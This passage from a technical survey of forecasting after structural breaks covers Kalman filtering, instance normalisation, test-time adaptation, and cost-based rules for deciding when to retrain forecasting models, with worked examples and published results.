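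Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) found in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* that a simple autoregression for monthly UK GDP fitted the 2020 lockdowns very badly but forecast the following 18 months well. Adding seven indicators for the lockdown period improved the fit but made the forecasts much worse. They explain that ignoring a break pushes the estimated autoregressive coefficient towards 1, so the model's forecasts stay close to the latest value, like those of a differenced model. As a remedy, they multiply each selected step variable by the previous value of the series and add the products to the model, which lets the coefficient change as well as the level. This can improve forecasts markedly when the dynamics have shifted.

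### Models that adjust every day

Exponential smoothing moves its estimate of the level by a fraction α of each error, so it recovers from a shift without an alarm or a refit. A state-space model derives that fraction from assumptions about how the series changes. In the simplest version, the observation is the level plus noise with variance σ², and the level itself changes each day by a random step with variance Q. Let P be the variance of the current estimate of the level. The Kalman filter then processes each new value in three steps:

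1. Compute the gain, K = P / (P + σ²).
2. Move the estimated level by K times the forecast error.
3. Replace P with (1 − K)P + Q.

The gain sets the model's memory. If Q is zero, the level never changes, P shrinks with every observation, and the gain falls like 1/t, so the forecast is the average of an expanding window. If Q is positive, the gain settles at a constant value that increases with Q, and the filter becomes exponential smoothing with α = K. Its estimate is as noisy as an equally weighted average of (2 − K)/K days. A gain of 5% corresponds to 39 days of memory, and a gain of 30% to about six.

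A user who knows that a break occurred can raise P once, which makes the filter rely on new data for a while. The next table compares this reset with constant gains in the running example at d = 20. The reset adds 400 to P after day 80 and keeps Q at zero. The last column gives the increase in MSFE five days later if no break occurred.

| Setting | First gain after the break | Bias after 1 day | After 5 days | After 20 days | Cost without a break |
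|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 0, no reset | 1% | 19.8 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Constant gain of 5% | 5% | 19.0 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Constant gain of 30% | 30% | 14.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Q = 0 with a reset | 80% | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.1 |

The constant gain of 30% adds 17.6 to the MSFE on every quiet day. An unnecessary reset adds more at first, 64 after one day, but only about 5 after 20 days. A model with a long memory and occasional resets can therefore beat one with a permanently short memory if the alarms are reliable.

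### French electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown

The first COVID-19 lockdown was a severe test of these methods. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) started from a generalised additive model (GAM), the main type of forecaster at the electricity company EDF. The model adds up smooth curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019.

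A few weeks of lockdown data were far too little to re-estimate all the curves. Obst and colleagues froze the curves and used a Kalman filter to adjust a multiplier on each, which left about ten numbers to track. They also tried a version that reset the filter by adding a large variance to the multipliers at the start of lockdown. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error.

| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
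|---|---|---|---|
| GAM with fixed parameters | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM plus an ARIMA model of its errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
| Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with reset | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuned GAM | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The fixed GAM's error more than tripled even though its inputs included the load of the previous day and the previous week, so giving old parameters new inputs was not enough. The reset cut the Kalman filter's error in the first month by a quarter, but it relied on knowing the date of the break, which is easy for a national lockdown but hard for most other breaks. All of these errors are somewhat lower than they would be in practice, because the models used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

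Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, which had locked down a week before France, to adapt their French model. They measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed, rescaled those changes, and applied them to the French model. Over the first two days, the adapted model had a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the fixed GAM and 2,674 for the filter with a reset. The advantage did not last, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

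One forecast in the combination treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error was high, at 6.09% in the first month. But it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, and including it lowered the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

### What instance normalisation absorbs

Neural forecasters usually read a fixed stretch of recent values, the look-back window. Many of them rescale each window before making a forecast, a step called instance normalisation. The common version, RevIN, subtracts the window's mean m and divides by its standard deviation s. After the network f has made its forecast, RevIN reverses the operation:

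forecast = m + s × f((window − m) / s).

If every value in the window rises by 20, the network receives the same input and the final forecast rises by 20. A level shift therefore does no harm once the whole window lies after the break. Until then, the window contains a step. In the running example with d = 20, a 100-day window has a mean of 104, and the network must infer the higher current level from the shape of the normalised data.

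Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained the same neural network with different kinds of normalisation and tested it on later dates and unseen users. With a look-back of 504 steps and a horizon of 24, using a single mean and standard deviation for all the training data gave a mean squared error of 22.3 on electricity data, which reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) cut to 0.92. On road traffic, where levels differed little between training and test data, RevIN raised the error from 6.0 to 6.8. RevIN's learned scale and offset made practically no difference.

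Normalisation cannot correct for a change in how past values relate to future ones. Suppose a daily series that was above its mean used to stay half as far above it the next day, but now falls half as far below it, with the reverse for values below the mean. Normalised windows still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so these statistics don't show the change. If the last value is one standard deviation above the mean, a network trained before the change predicts +0.5, but the expected outcome is now −0.5.

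RevIN also handles continuing drift poorly. It restores the mean of the look-back window at every step of the horizon, and *FreqLite* (2026) points out that the resulting error grows with the horizon. If a series rises by 0.2 a day, the mean of a 100-day window is about 10 too low for tomorrow and 16 too low for 30 days ahead, so the network has to learn to add the difference. *FreqLite* adds a correction that depends on the horizon and extends the drift observed within the window.

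Normalisation can also discard information contained in a series' level. A nearly full car park cannot gain many more cars, but after normalisation its data may look just like a half-empty one's. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) therefore tests versions that remove only part of the mean or standard deviation.

### Fine-tuning and online learning

Fine-tuning, also called a warm start, continues training from the old weights on recent data. The number of training steps controls how far the weights move from their old values. Suppose each step in the running example closes 5% of the gap between the current estimate and the average of the last 20 days. The model closes 64% of the original gap after 20 steps and 95% after 60. Stopping early therefore keeps some weight on the old data, much like averaging a full-history forecast with a post-break one.

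Obst and colleagues fine-tuned their GAM by taking 50 to 100 steps from its pre-lockdown coefficients, and in the first month its error came within 0.05 percentage points of the best Kalman filter's. Only the coefficients on past load changed noticeably. They had been fitted to the usual changes in demand from one day of the week to the next, but under lockdown every day resembled a Saturday.

Online learning repeats such updates as outcomes arrive. *DBCM* (2026) lists several designs for neural forecasters. FSNet combines fast adaptation with slower, more stable learning, OneNet combines several models, and PROCEED is designed to anticipate the next shift instead of reacting to the last one. At long horizons, all of them must wait longer for the outcomes they learn from. Some published results avoided this delay by leaking future values into the updates, which is a validation problem.

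### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation leaves the trained network frozen and updates small modules around it. TAFAS (2025) adjusts both the network's input and output, with gates that control how much of each adjustment to apply. *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) introduced PETSA, a smaller alternative that uses low-rank adapters, which replace a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. For 96 time steps, a rank-4 adapter has 768 entries instead of the full matrix's 9,216.

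TAFAS and PETSA also learn from forecasts that are still running. Ten days into a 30-day forecast, for example, they compare the first ten values with the outcomes, update the modules and revise the remaining 20 values. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, compared this with making a new forecast that takes the ten outcomes as inputs, without updating the modules. The new forecast was generally more accurate on the dates that both covered, so the newest values are often more useful as inputs than as training data.

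Wang and colleagues update only from forecasts whose full forecast period has ended. Their module splits the input and the forecast into cycles of different lengths and learns a correction for each cycle. They report competitive accuracy with far fewer trainable parameters than earlier modules.

Kim and colleagues reran TAFAS and PETSA on DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, and compared them with their own combination method. The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the frozen model at a horizon of 96 steps. The first dataset contains transformer measurements, and the last contains exchange rates.

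| Dataset | TAFAS | PETSA | Combination by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | +7.3% | −2.1% | −7.5% |
| Weather | +0.7% | −1.5% | −4.8% |
| Electricity | +1.7% | +2.9% | −2.5% |
| Exchange | −17.0% | −19.9% | −9.4% |

On three other datasets, each method reduced the error by 0.3% to 2.5%. The methods did not differ significantly in a rank test, but there were only seven datasets and results varied widely between runs. The gains on exchange rates also depended heavily on learning from unfinished forecasts. When Kim and colleagues let PETSA learn only from completed ones, its gain fell from 19.9% to 3.3%.

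### Correcting a model that nobody can retrain

Many users of time-series foundation models, and anyone who relies on a grid operator's published forecast, receive forecasts but have no access to the model's weights. Kim and colleagues designed their method for such cases. Like Obst and colleagues, they combine several forecasts and weight each one according to its past errors, but they always include the original, uncorrected forecast. Of the other two, one adds a correction fitted once on old data, and the other adds a correction that keeps learning.

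Whenever outcomes are complete, the method multiplies each forecast's weight by exp(−0.1 × loss), then rescales the weights to sum to one. The loss is the squared error divided by the original model's usual squared error. If two forecasts start with equal weights and have average losses of 1.0 and 1.5, the worse one has a weight of 8% after 50 updates. A harmful correction therefore loses its influence, but only after it has made some forecasts worse. To limit this harm, Kim and colleagues first run the same updates on past data to set the starting weights.

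The method was tested on two foundation models, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM, each with about 200 million parameters. Across seven datasets, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 11.5% for Chronos-Bolt and 10.5% for TimesFM. In the worst cases, the error rose by 0.15% and 0.04%, respectively. Most of the large gains came from two datasets, and on several others the improvement was below 2%. These are ordinary benchmarks, so they don't show how well the corrections would work after a sudden large break.

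On the grid operators' forecasts, the combination reduced the average error in all seven zones, by between 0.1% in Belgium and 57% in Hungary. The learning correction alone would have raised the error in Denmark by 85%. Adding the intercept correction to the combination increased the average gain from 13.7% to 20.9%, but made the Danish forecasts 5% worse. A correction that changes quickly is hard to weight properly because it has already changed by the time its errors are known.

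The method also depends on accurate outcome data. Grid operators publish a provisional figure for load within an hour and a settled one up to three months later. Kim and colleagues scored the combination on the settled figures. When it had learned from provisional figures, it improved forecasts in only four of the seven zones, because all its corrections had learned the same bias. Learning from the settled figures restored the improvement in all seven, even with a 30-day delay. A company whose sales figures change after returns and late invoices would face the same choice between fast and accurate feedback.

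## Deciding when to retrain: calendar, alarm or cost rule

Corrections and daily updates can postpone a refit, but a forecaster's owner still needs a policy for when to retrain it. The cheapest policy is never to retrain. A calendar policy retrains at fixed intervals, such as the first of every month. An alarm policy retrains whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. A cost rule retrains when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the cost of retraining.

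### When a retrain pays for itself

In the running example with d = 5, a forecaster trained on all 100 days has an avoidable MSFE of 17, compared with 5 for one trained only on the 20 days since the break. Switching to the shorter window reduces squared error by an average of 12 units a day. If the cost of a retrain is equivalent to 150 units, the reduction in error offsets it after 150/12 = 12.5 days.

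| Shift d | All 100 days | Last 20 days | Saved per day | Days to recover 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Never |
| 5 | 17 | 5 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 65 | 5 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 257 | 5 | 252 | 0.6 |

These figures assume that the series does not change again and that neither model is refitted in the meantime. A shop that will stop selling the product in ten days would do better not to retrain the forecaster at d = 5.

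The hard part of a cost rule is expressing the costs of retraining and of forecast errors in the same unit. If a retrain costs €300 in computing and staff time, and each unit of squared error costs a shop €2 in waste and lost sales, the retrain costs as much as 150 units of squared error. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues also count the work of collecting and cleaning data and the risk of deploying a new model in *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025). *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) leaves the conversion rate for the system's administrator to set. In its example, five seconds of training are equivalent to 150 misclassified cases.

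The owner also has to allow for the possibility that no break has occurred. In that case, dropping the first 80 days raises the avoidable MSFE from 1 to 5. If p is the probability of a real break with d = 5, retraining on the last 20 days saves on average

12p − 4(1 − p) = 16p − 4

units a day. At p = 0.5 the saving is 4 units, and the retrain takes 37.5 days to pay for itself. Below p = 0.25 it makes the forecasts worse on average, even if it costs nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored series, only about one alarm in 80 was genuine, so switching to a short window after every alarm would do more harm than good.

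### How often a calendar should retrain

Suppose the level takes a small random step every day, with variance q. A frozen forecaster's MSFE then rises by q a day. If each retrain costs K and brings the forecaster fully up to date, retraining every T days has an average daily cost of about

K/T + qT/2,

which is lowest at T = √(2K/q). With K = 150 and q = 1/3, the best interval is 30 days, at a cost of 10 units a day. Retraining every 15 days or every 60 days costs 12.5. An interval wrong by a factor of two thus adds only a quarter to the cost, which makes a roughly tuned calendar hard to beat when change is slow and steady.

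A calendar can also respond to a small break sooner than an alarm. With monthly retraining, the next refit comes about 15 days after a break on average. With the settings used earlier, CUSUM takes 38 days on average to detect a shift of d = 5, although it detects large shifts much faster. The calendar's advantage for small shifts depends on the training window, because a refit on the full history still uses mostly old data.

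### Calendar studies on stable series

Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, studied exponential smoothing on two large collections of monthly and daily series. They compared policies ranging from never updating the model to choosing its form again and re-estimating its parameters at every review. Intermediate policies, such as re-estimating some parameters while keeping the form, were about as accurate as full updating or better, and took much less computing. Spiliotis and Petropoulos report similar conclusions for popular machine-learning methods.

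Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, asked the same question about global models, each of which learns from many series together. Zanotti tested ten models, including linear regression, several decision-tree methods and neural networks, on daily sales of individual products in Walmart stores (M5) and weekly sales by mostly online retailers (VN1). Two of the slower models, random forest and LSTM, ran only on VN1. Each policy was tested over a full year, and the models were refitted on all available history whenever a retrain was due.

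| | M5, daily | VN1, weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 28,298 | 15,053 |
| Retraining intervals | 7 to 364 days | 1 to 52 weeks |
| Point forecasts with less retraining | Almost unchanged for most models | Often slightly better |
| Probabilistic forecasts with less retraining | Gradually worse, by up to 5–6% | Better up to about 4 weeks, then worse |
| Best interval for point forecasts | 3–4 weeks | 8–10 weeks |
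| Best interval for probabilistic forecasts | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Even without retraining, point forecast error rose by less than 5% for most models, with CatBoost the main exception. The probabilistic forecasts, which estimate quantiles such as the sales level that demand will exceed on 5% of days, were more sensitive to reduced retraining. Zanotti derived them from each model's errors on held-out data. With less retraining, those errors probably became an outdated guide to current uncertainty.

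Zanotti attributes the results to stable demand, without strong trends or concept drift. Retraining helps little on a stable series: if nothing changes in the running example, adding a third year to two years of history lowers the MSFE of a plain average by only about 0.05%. These studies are therefore good evidence against weekly retraining of a model that already has years of relevant data, but they provide almost no evidence about how long to wait before retraining after a break.

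A 5% loss of accuracy can also matter. With d = 5 in the running example, using all 100 days instead of the last 20 raises the root mean squared error from 10.2 to 10.8, or 5.6%. After a shift of this size, a retrain costing 150 units recovers its cost in under two weeks.

Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, although neural networks on the daily data saved much less. For a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimated that computing would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining on daily data and $250,000 with no retraining. If every store stocks every product, that is a billion series, and the saving is a twentieth of a cent per series, which even a tiny loss from worse forecasts could outweigh. The stronger argument for retraining less often is that accuracy hardly changed and each retrain takes staff time. In *The cost of ensembling*,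 Zanotti (2025) found a similar pattern when combining the models' forecasts. Less retraining cut costs substantially and had little effect on accuracy, especially for point forecasts.

### Retraining on an alarm at a bank

The workload of a bank's servers is less predictable than supermarket sales, because software updates and changes in customer behaviour alter it. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues tested alarm-based retraining at ING, a Dutch bank. They used about nine months of hourly data on processor and memory use from eight machines, which gave 16 series. Each series had its own forecaster, a set of decision trees that predicted the next two weeks.

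Their detector, FEDD, looks at the series itself and does not use forecast errors. It works as follows:

1. Summarise a reference window of eight weeks by features such as its variance, autocorrelation and skewness.
2. Compute the same features for the latest two weeks.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of features, and signal drift if a moving average of these distances becomes unusually large.

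They retrained a forecaster on all available data at the end of any week in which FEDD had signalled drift. The weekly schedule kept retraining within working hours, when a data scientist could check the new model.

This policy needed 50% to 67% fewer retrains than monthly retraining. Its error was lower for seven series, higher for eight and unchanged for one. On average it was less than 1% higher, and most of the differences were small. The big exception was Machine 3's memory use, where the error was 19% higher. The error for that machine's processor series was 6% higher.

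The result supports retraining less often, but it doesn't show that the alarms came at good times to retrain. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues did not test a calendar with equally few retrains, and retraining every two months would also have saved half the work. For many series, the error of a forecaster that was never retrained stayed fairly steady throughout, so the exact dates may not have mattered much.

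### Why an alarm is not a reason to retrain

A detector tests whether the data have changed, but whether to retrain depends on how much the change harms the forecasts and whether a new fit would reduce that harm. A forecaster may already have adjusted through its inputs, or the change may be only in the noise, which a refit can't reduce. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the firm's data have drifted, but retraining would hardly improve the predictions its customers use.

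One option is to act only on severe shifts. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this idea on Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two time-series foundation models (large forecasters pretrained on many datasets). Using three collections of traffic data, they kept both models frozen and compared their errors between weekdays and weekends, between peak and off-peak hours, and between groups of sensors in different places.

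Their main measure of severity was the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. For a pure level shift, it equals the size of the shift. The table gives this distance and the change in mean absolute error for the San Diego traffic counts.

| Shift | Wasserstein-1 distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday to weekend | 55 | +29% | +8% |
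| To sensors in another area | 93 | −26% | −26% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142 | −34% | −35% |

Forecast accuracy fell most under the mildest shift and improved under the most severe one. Across all nine comparisons in the three datasets, the rank correlation between severity and loss of accuracy was −0.47, not significantly different from zero. Two other measures of severity predicted the loss no better. Because off-peak traffic may be easier to forecast, Bishi and colleagues also measured accuracy relative to a historical average, which gave a correlation of 0.02.

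This is partly because both models normalise their inputs, much as RevIN does. Adding 1,000 to every input and outcome therefore leaves their errors unchanged but produces a Wasserstein distance of 1,000. Severity measured on raw data largely reflects changes in level and scale, which normalisation removes. A shift in level causes lasting errors for the plain average in the running example, so severity is a much better guide there.

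Retraining on more data also failed to help unless the data included the new conditions. Bishi and colleagues trained a traffic network on weekdays only and tested it on weekends, where its error averaged 29.3 vehicles per 15 minutes. Training on the same amount of data with weekends included reduced the error to 15.4. Switching by date was a better response for the frozen models. Using Chronos-2 on weekdays and a historical average on weekends gave a weekend error of 21.6, compared with 26.1 for Chronos-2 alone and 23.8 for TimesFM.

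This study covers only traffic data and two models, and most of its shifts are recurring patterns instead of lasting breaks. It still shows that a small measured shift can harm forecasts while a large one does not. After an alarm, the owner should therefore check recent forecast errors and, if possible, compare the current model's forecasts with those of a refitted model before deploying the refitted one.

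### Rules that estimate the cost of waiting

CARA, the algorithm of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, compares the cost of retraining with a staleness cost, the loss from keeping the old model. It estimates that loss from new labelled data, giving more weight to cases similar to those the model now has to predict:

cost of one prediction = average of [similarity to a labelled case × model's loss on that case].

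CARA adds up these costs over the current predictions. It then subtracts the total it gets by using the data from the last training date instead. This removes errors that retraining could not fix, such as those on cases that were already hard to classify. The algorithm comes in three versions:

- The threshold version retrains when the staleness cost of the current batch reaches a limit.
- The cumulative version adds up the staleness cost since the last retrain and retrains when the sum reaches a limit.
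- The periodic version retrains at a fixed interval.

CARA sets each version's limit or interval to the value that would have had the lowest total cost on past data. The periodic version is a calendar schedule whose interval accounts for the cost of retraining.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA on yes-or-no classification. The table shows how far each policy's total cost exceeded that of the best schedule in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs. DDM is a detector that monitors a classifier's error rate.

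| Dataset | CARA, threshold version | Never retrain | ADWIN alarms | DDM alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 189% | 74% | 57% |

On electricity prices, never retraining had a much lower cost score than retraining at every alarm. But the score uses CARA's own estimate of staleness, which favours CARA. When Mahadevan and Mathioudakis measured actual accuracy, retraining at ADWIN alarms gave higher accuracy than CARA on all three datasets (80% against 66% on forest cover), but required far more retrains on two of them. The better policy depends on the cost of a retrain, and a drift detector has no setting for that cost.

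Regol and colleagues forecast the performance of the models themselves. Their objective for T future periods is

total cost = α × number of retrains + sum of the model's error rates in all T periods,

where α is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. Their method, UPF, works as follows:

1. Collect the error rates of several past models on all later batches of data.
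2. Fit a small regression that predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the date of use, the gap between them and a summary of the shift in the data.
3. Use it to forecast the errors of the current model and of models not yet trained, with a probability distribution for each.
4. Estimate the distribution of total future cost with a retrain now and without one. Retrain if the 95th percentile is lower with the retrain.

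Comparing the 95th percentiles makes the decision depend on bad outcomes as well as average ones. Regol and colleagues also derive a quick check that can rule out retraining. If one more batch of training data never changes the error rate by more than L, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrains. With T = 10, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the limit is about 0.5, so the best schedule has no retrains.

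UPF had the lowest total cost on all but one of seven classification datasets, two of them synthetic. The exception was flight delays, where CARA was slightly better. For electricity prices with α = 0.9, the best schedule in hindsight had no retrains, and UPF averaged 0.1. With α = 0.1, the best schedule averaged 5.6 retrains and UPF only 2.5, so UPF was too cautious when the retraining cost was low, though its total cost was still lower than the other policies'. A forecasting version needs a different probability distribution because squared forecast errors have no upper limit, while error rates lie between 0 and 1.

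### Learning debt

In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, Katz (2026) compares the deployed model with a "shadow" copy that learns from every new observation. Both models are Bayesian, so each represents uncertainty about its parameters as a probability distribution. Learning debt is how far the shadow model's distribution is from the deployed model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

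In the running example, suppose the deployed model has learned the level from 80 days and its shadow from all 100, with no prior information and a known noise level. The debt averages 0.51 after a shift of d = 5, but it still averages 0.11 without a break because the shadow keeps learning and the deployed model does not. Katz therefore subtracts the debt that is normal for a model of the same age and retrains when the remainder exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the one that gives the lowest total cost in trial runs.

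Katz simulated regressions with abrupt changes, gradual drift and changes in variance. Combining these with four shift probabilities and six retraining costs gave 72 settings. The threshold rule had a lower total cost than a tuned calendar in all 72, by about a third on average. It beat a tuned CUSUM in 58, but by only 2.5% on average. When the retraining cost was very low, the threshold rule beat the calendar in 48 settings and CUSUM in 26.

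Calendar retraining may have been a weak baseline. In simulations without any shift, it retrained about 47 times in 200 periods and cost three times as much as never retraining. CUSUM is a stronger baseline, and the results against it are close. The simulated models were also simple enough to calculate the debt exactly, which isn't possible for most forecasters in use.

Two more elaborate versions of the rule estimate the loss from waiting one more period and retrain if it exceeds the retraining cost. One beat CUSUM in only six of the 72 settings, and the other in only two. This may be because they consider the loss over a single period, while the gain from a retrain lasts for many. At d = 5 in the running example, waiting costs 12 units a day and a retrain costs 150, so a day-by-day comparison would never retrain, although a retrain would recover its cost in 12.5 days. Katz notes that a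 full solution would include the value of later periods. The threshold rule includes it indirectly, because the total cost of each trial run covers all its periods.

Katz also describes booking data from Airbnb, where a change in payment policy on 26 January 2024 led customers to book closer to their trips. A learning-debt rule called for retraining on 8 March, 16 weeks before the next date on a half-yearly calendar. This version retrains when the probability that the model is stale exceeds

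cost of a needless retrain / (cost of a needless retrain + cost of waiting one more week with a stale model).

Katz set the cost of a needless retrain at twice that of a stale week, which makes the threshold two-thirds. Over two years, the rule's cost was 64% lower than the calendar schedule's, although it triggered one needless retrain before the change. The case involves a single event and a schedule that retrained very infrequently.

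### Learning from forecast errors when to retrain

PILOT is a trigger designed for forecasters. Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, train a small neural network to predict when a forecaster's errors are about to grow:

1. Run a frozen forecaster on past data. For each date, subtract its average squared error over the previous 48 hours from its average over the next 48.
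2. Train the network to predict this difference from recent errors, including their sign, size and short-term averages.
3. In live use, compute the network's score from forecasts whose outcomes are complete.
4. Retrain if the score is more than one standard deviation above its running average and at least 100 hours have passed since the last retrain.

Each retrain continues from the old weights and uses the latest 1,000 observations. Kwak and colleagues tested PILOT on eight public datasets with DLinear (a linear model), iTransformer (a transformer) and TimesNet (a convolutional model). They compared it with never retraining, calendar retraining, ADWIN, KSWIN, CARA and UPF. PILOT had the best average rank with each model and was significantly more accurate in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The other four, including one with calendar retraining, all used TimesNet.

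The calendar was a strong baseline because Kwak and colleagues tuned its interval on validation data. The next table gives the change in mean squared error from using PILOT instead of the calendar. The first four datasets contain transformer measurements.

| Dataset | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | −0.3% | −3.4% | +1.9% |
| ETTh2 | 0.0% | −1.4% | −1.7% |
| ETTm1 | 0.0% | −5.5% | −0.9% |
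| ETTm2 | −0.3% | −0.8% | +0.5% |
| Electricity | +0.3% | −1.0% | −0.1% |
| Exchange rates | −1.1% | +12.5% | −1.2% |
| Weather | −0.4% | −0.8% | −1.3% |
| Traffic | −0.1% | +0.4% | +1.8% |

Most of the gains are below 2%. On exchange rates with iTransformer, PILOT retrained about 21 times and ended with an error 20% higher than without retraining. The savings in computing also vary. On ETTm2, retraining TimesNet took 49 seconds with PILOT and 102 with the calendar schedule, but on electricity with DLinear, PILOT retrained more often than the calendar schedule did.

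To test whether PILOT's timing mattered, Kwak and colleagues compared it with the same number of retrains spread evenly over the test period, using DLinear. PILOT did better on seven of the eight datasets. But some of the even-spacing results are hard to reconcile with those for the tuned calendar, which also spaces its retrains evenly. On ETTh1, the calendar's 16 retrains gave an error of 0.451, while about 17 evenly spaced ones gave 0.562. If such a small change in schedule can change the error that much, this comparison is weak evidence for PILOT's timing.

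A separate measure supports the argument against retraining at every alarm. Kwak and colleagues counted how many retrains came when the frozen model's errors were about to rise. The share was 71% for PILOT, 52% for ADWIN and 51% for KSWIN, compared with 48% for calendar retraining, which doesn't use the data. PILOT has an advantage on this measure because it learns to predict these rises. Rising errors don't guarantee that retraining will help, because the cause may be extra noise. Training PILOT on the measured benefit of past retrains instead made it slightly more accurate with TimesNet and slightly less accurate with the other two models.

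CARA and UPF both ranked below calendar retraining with all three forecasting models. But the ranking is based only on accuracy, and both rules are also meant to reduce the number of retrains. They may also work better on the classification tasks they were designed for than on forecasting.

### Retraining too soon

Retraining as soon as a break is known can be a mistake. Suppose the forecaster in the running example has been frozen since day 80, and its owner can retrain it only once in the 60 days after the break, using only post-break data. Retraining early ends the bias sooner but leaves the forecaster with a noisy estimate for the rest of the period. The table gives the total avoidable squared error over the 60 days.

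| Days waited before retraining | d = 5 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,953 | 3,703 |
| 4 | 1,505 | 3,005 |
| 10 | 763 | 4,513 |
| 15 | 694 | 6,319 |
| 30 | 888 | 12,138 |
| Never retrained | 1,575 | 24,075 |

The best wait is about 15 days for d = 5 and four days for d = 20. At d = 5, retraining after two days is almost twice as bad as never retraining. A second retrain can correct one done too early. With d = 5, retraining after five days and again after 20 gives a total of 631, but this is only 63 less than retraining once after 15 days, too little to justify the additional 150 units for the second retrain.

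Something similar probably happened with ING's Machine 3, whose workload changed suddenly and often. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that the first retrain came before the forecaster had enough data to learn the new pattern. FEDD then entered the cooldown that follows each alarm, when it collects a new reference window and cannot raise another alarm. The series changed again during the cooldown, and the outdated model stayed in use. The researchers suggest retraining monthly for series like this one and using alarms for the rest.

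A cooldown prevents repeated retraining on nearly the same data and gives the new model time to build up a record of errors. But it should not block every response. A team could schedule a refit for a few weeks after each alarm, when more post-break data are available, and use an intercept correction in the meantime. It could also end the cooldown early after a very large error, once it has checked that the error isn't a recording mistake.

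### Forecasts that keep changing

Every retraining also changes forecasts that people may already have acted on. If a supplier has planned its deliveries around last week's forecast for December, a new forecast may mean changing orders or staff schedules even if it is no more accurate. Spiliotis and Petropoulos count this instability as a drawback of frequent updating, alongside computing time. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) examines forecast stability for ten global models and proposes ways to measure it for probabilistic forecasts.

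Forecast instability depends on the training window as well as the retraining schedule. If nothing changes in the running example and the owner refits once a week, any movement in the forecast is noise. With an expanding window that already contains 100 days, the forecast typically moves by about 0.3 at the next refit. With a rolling window of 20 days, it moves by about 1.9, because each refit replaces seven of the 20 values. If each change of plan costs money, the owner should add that expense to the cost of a retrain, which lengthens the best calendar interval and raises the threshold for a cost rule.

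## Validating the retrained forecaster

Before a retrained forecaster replaces the old one, its owner needs evidence that it will forecast better. The usual evidence is a backtest, which replays past dates and scores the forecasts each model would have made. If the break is recent, most of those dates fall before it, so an ordinary backtest can favour the wrong model.

### Rolling-origin evaluation

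Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecasting routine at many past dates. Zanotti describes the procedure:

1. Choose a first forecast origin that leaves enough earlier data for training.
2. Fit each candidate on data up to that origin only.
3. Forecast the next h observations and record the errors.
4. Move the origin forward by a fixed step. The training window either expands or drops its oldest data.
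5. Repeat until the data run out, then average the losses.

The backtest should follow the planned retraining routine. If the owner intends to retrain monthly, the backtest should refit the model monthly and only feed it new inputs between refits. If a detector chooses the training window, the backtest has to rerun the detector at every forecast origin.

A single hold-out uses one forecast origin. Hewamalage and colleagues object that this gives only one forecast for each step of the horizon, and that the result may reflect the season the test period falls in. After a break, a hold-out can also remove all the post-break data from training. In the running example (80 days at level 100, then 20 at 100 + d, with noise of standard deviation 10), holding out the last 30 days does this, so the owner cannot test a forecaster trained only on post-break data.

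Shuffled cross-validation assigns days to the training and test sets at random, so about four-fifths of the days in each set come from the old regime. For d = 5, the estimated MSFE of the full-history average is about 105, but its true MSFE for tomorrow is 117. For d = 20, the estimate is 166 and the true figure is 357.

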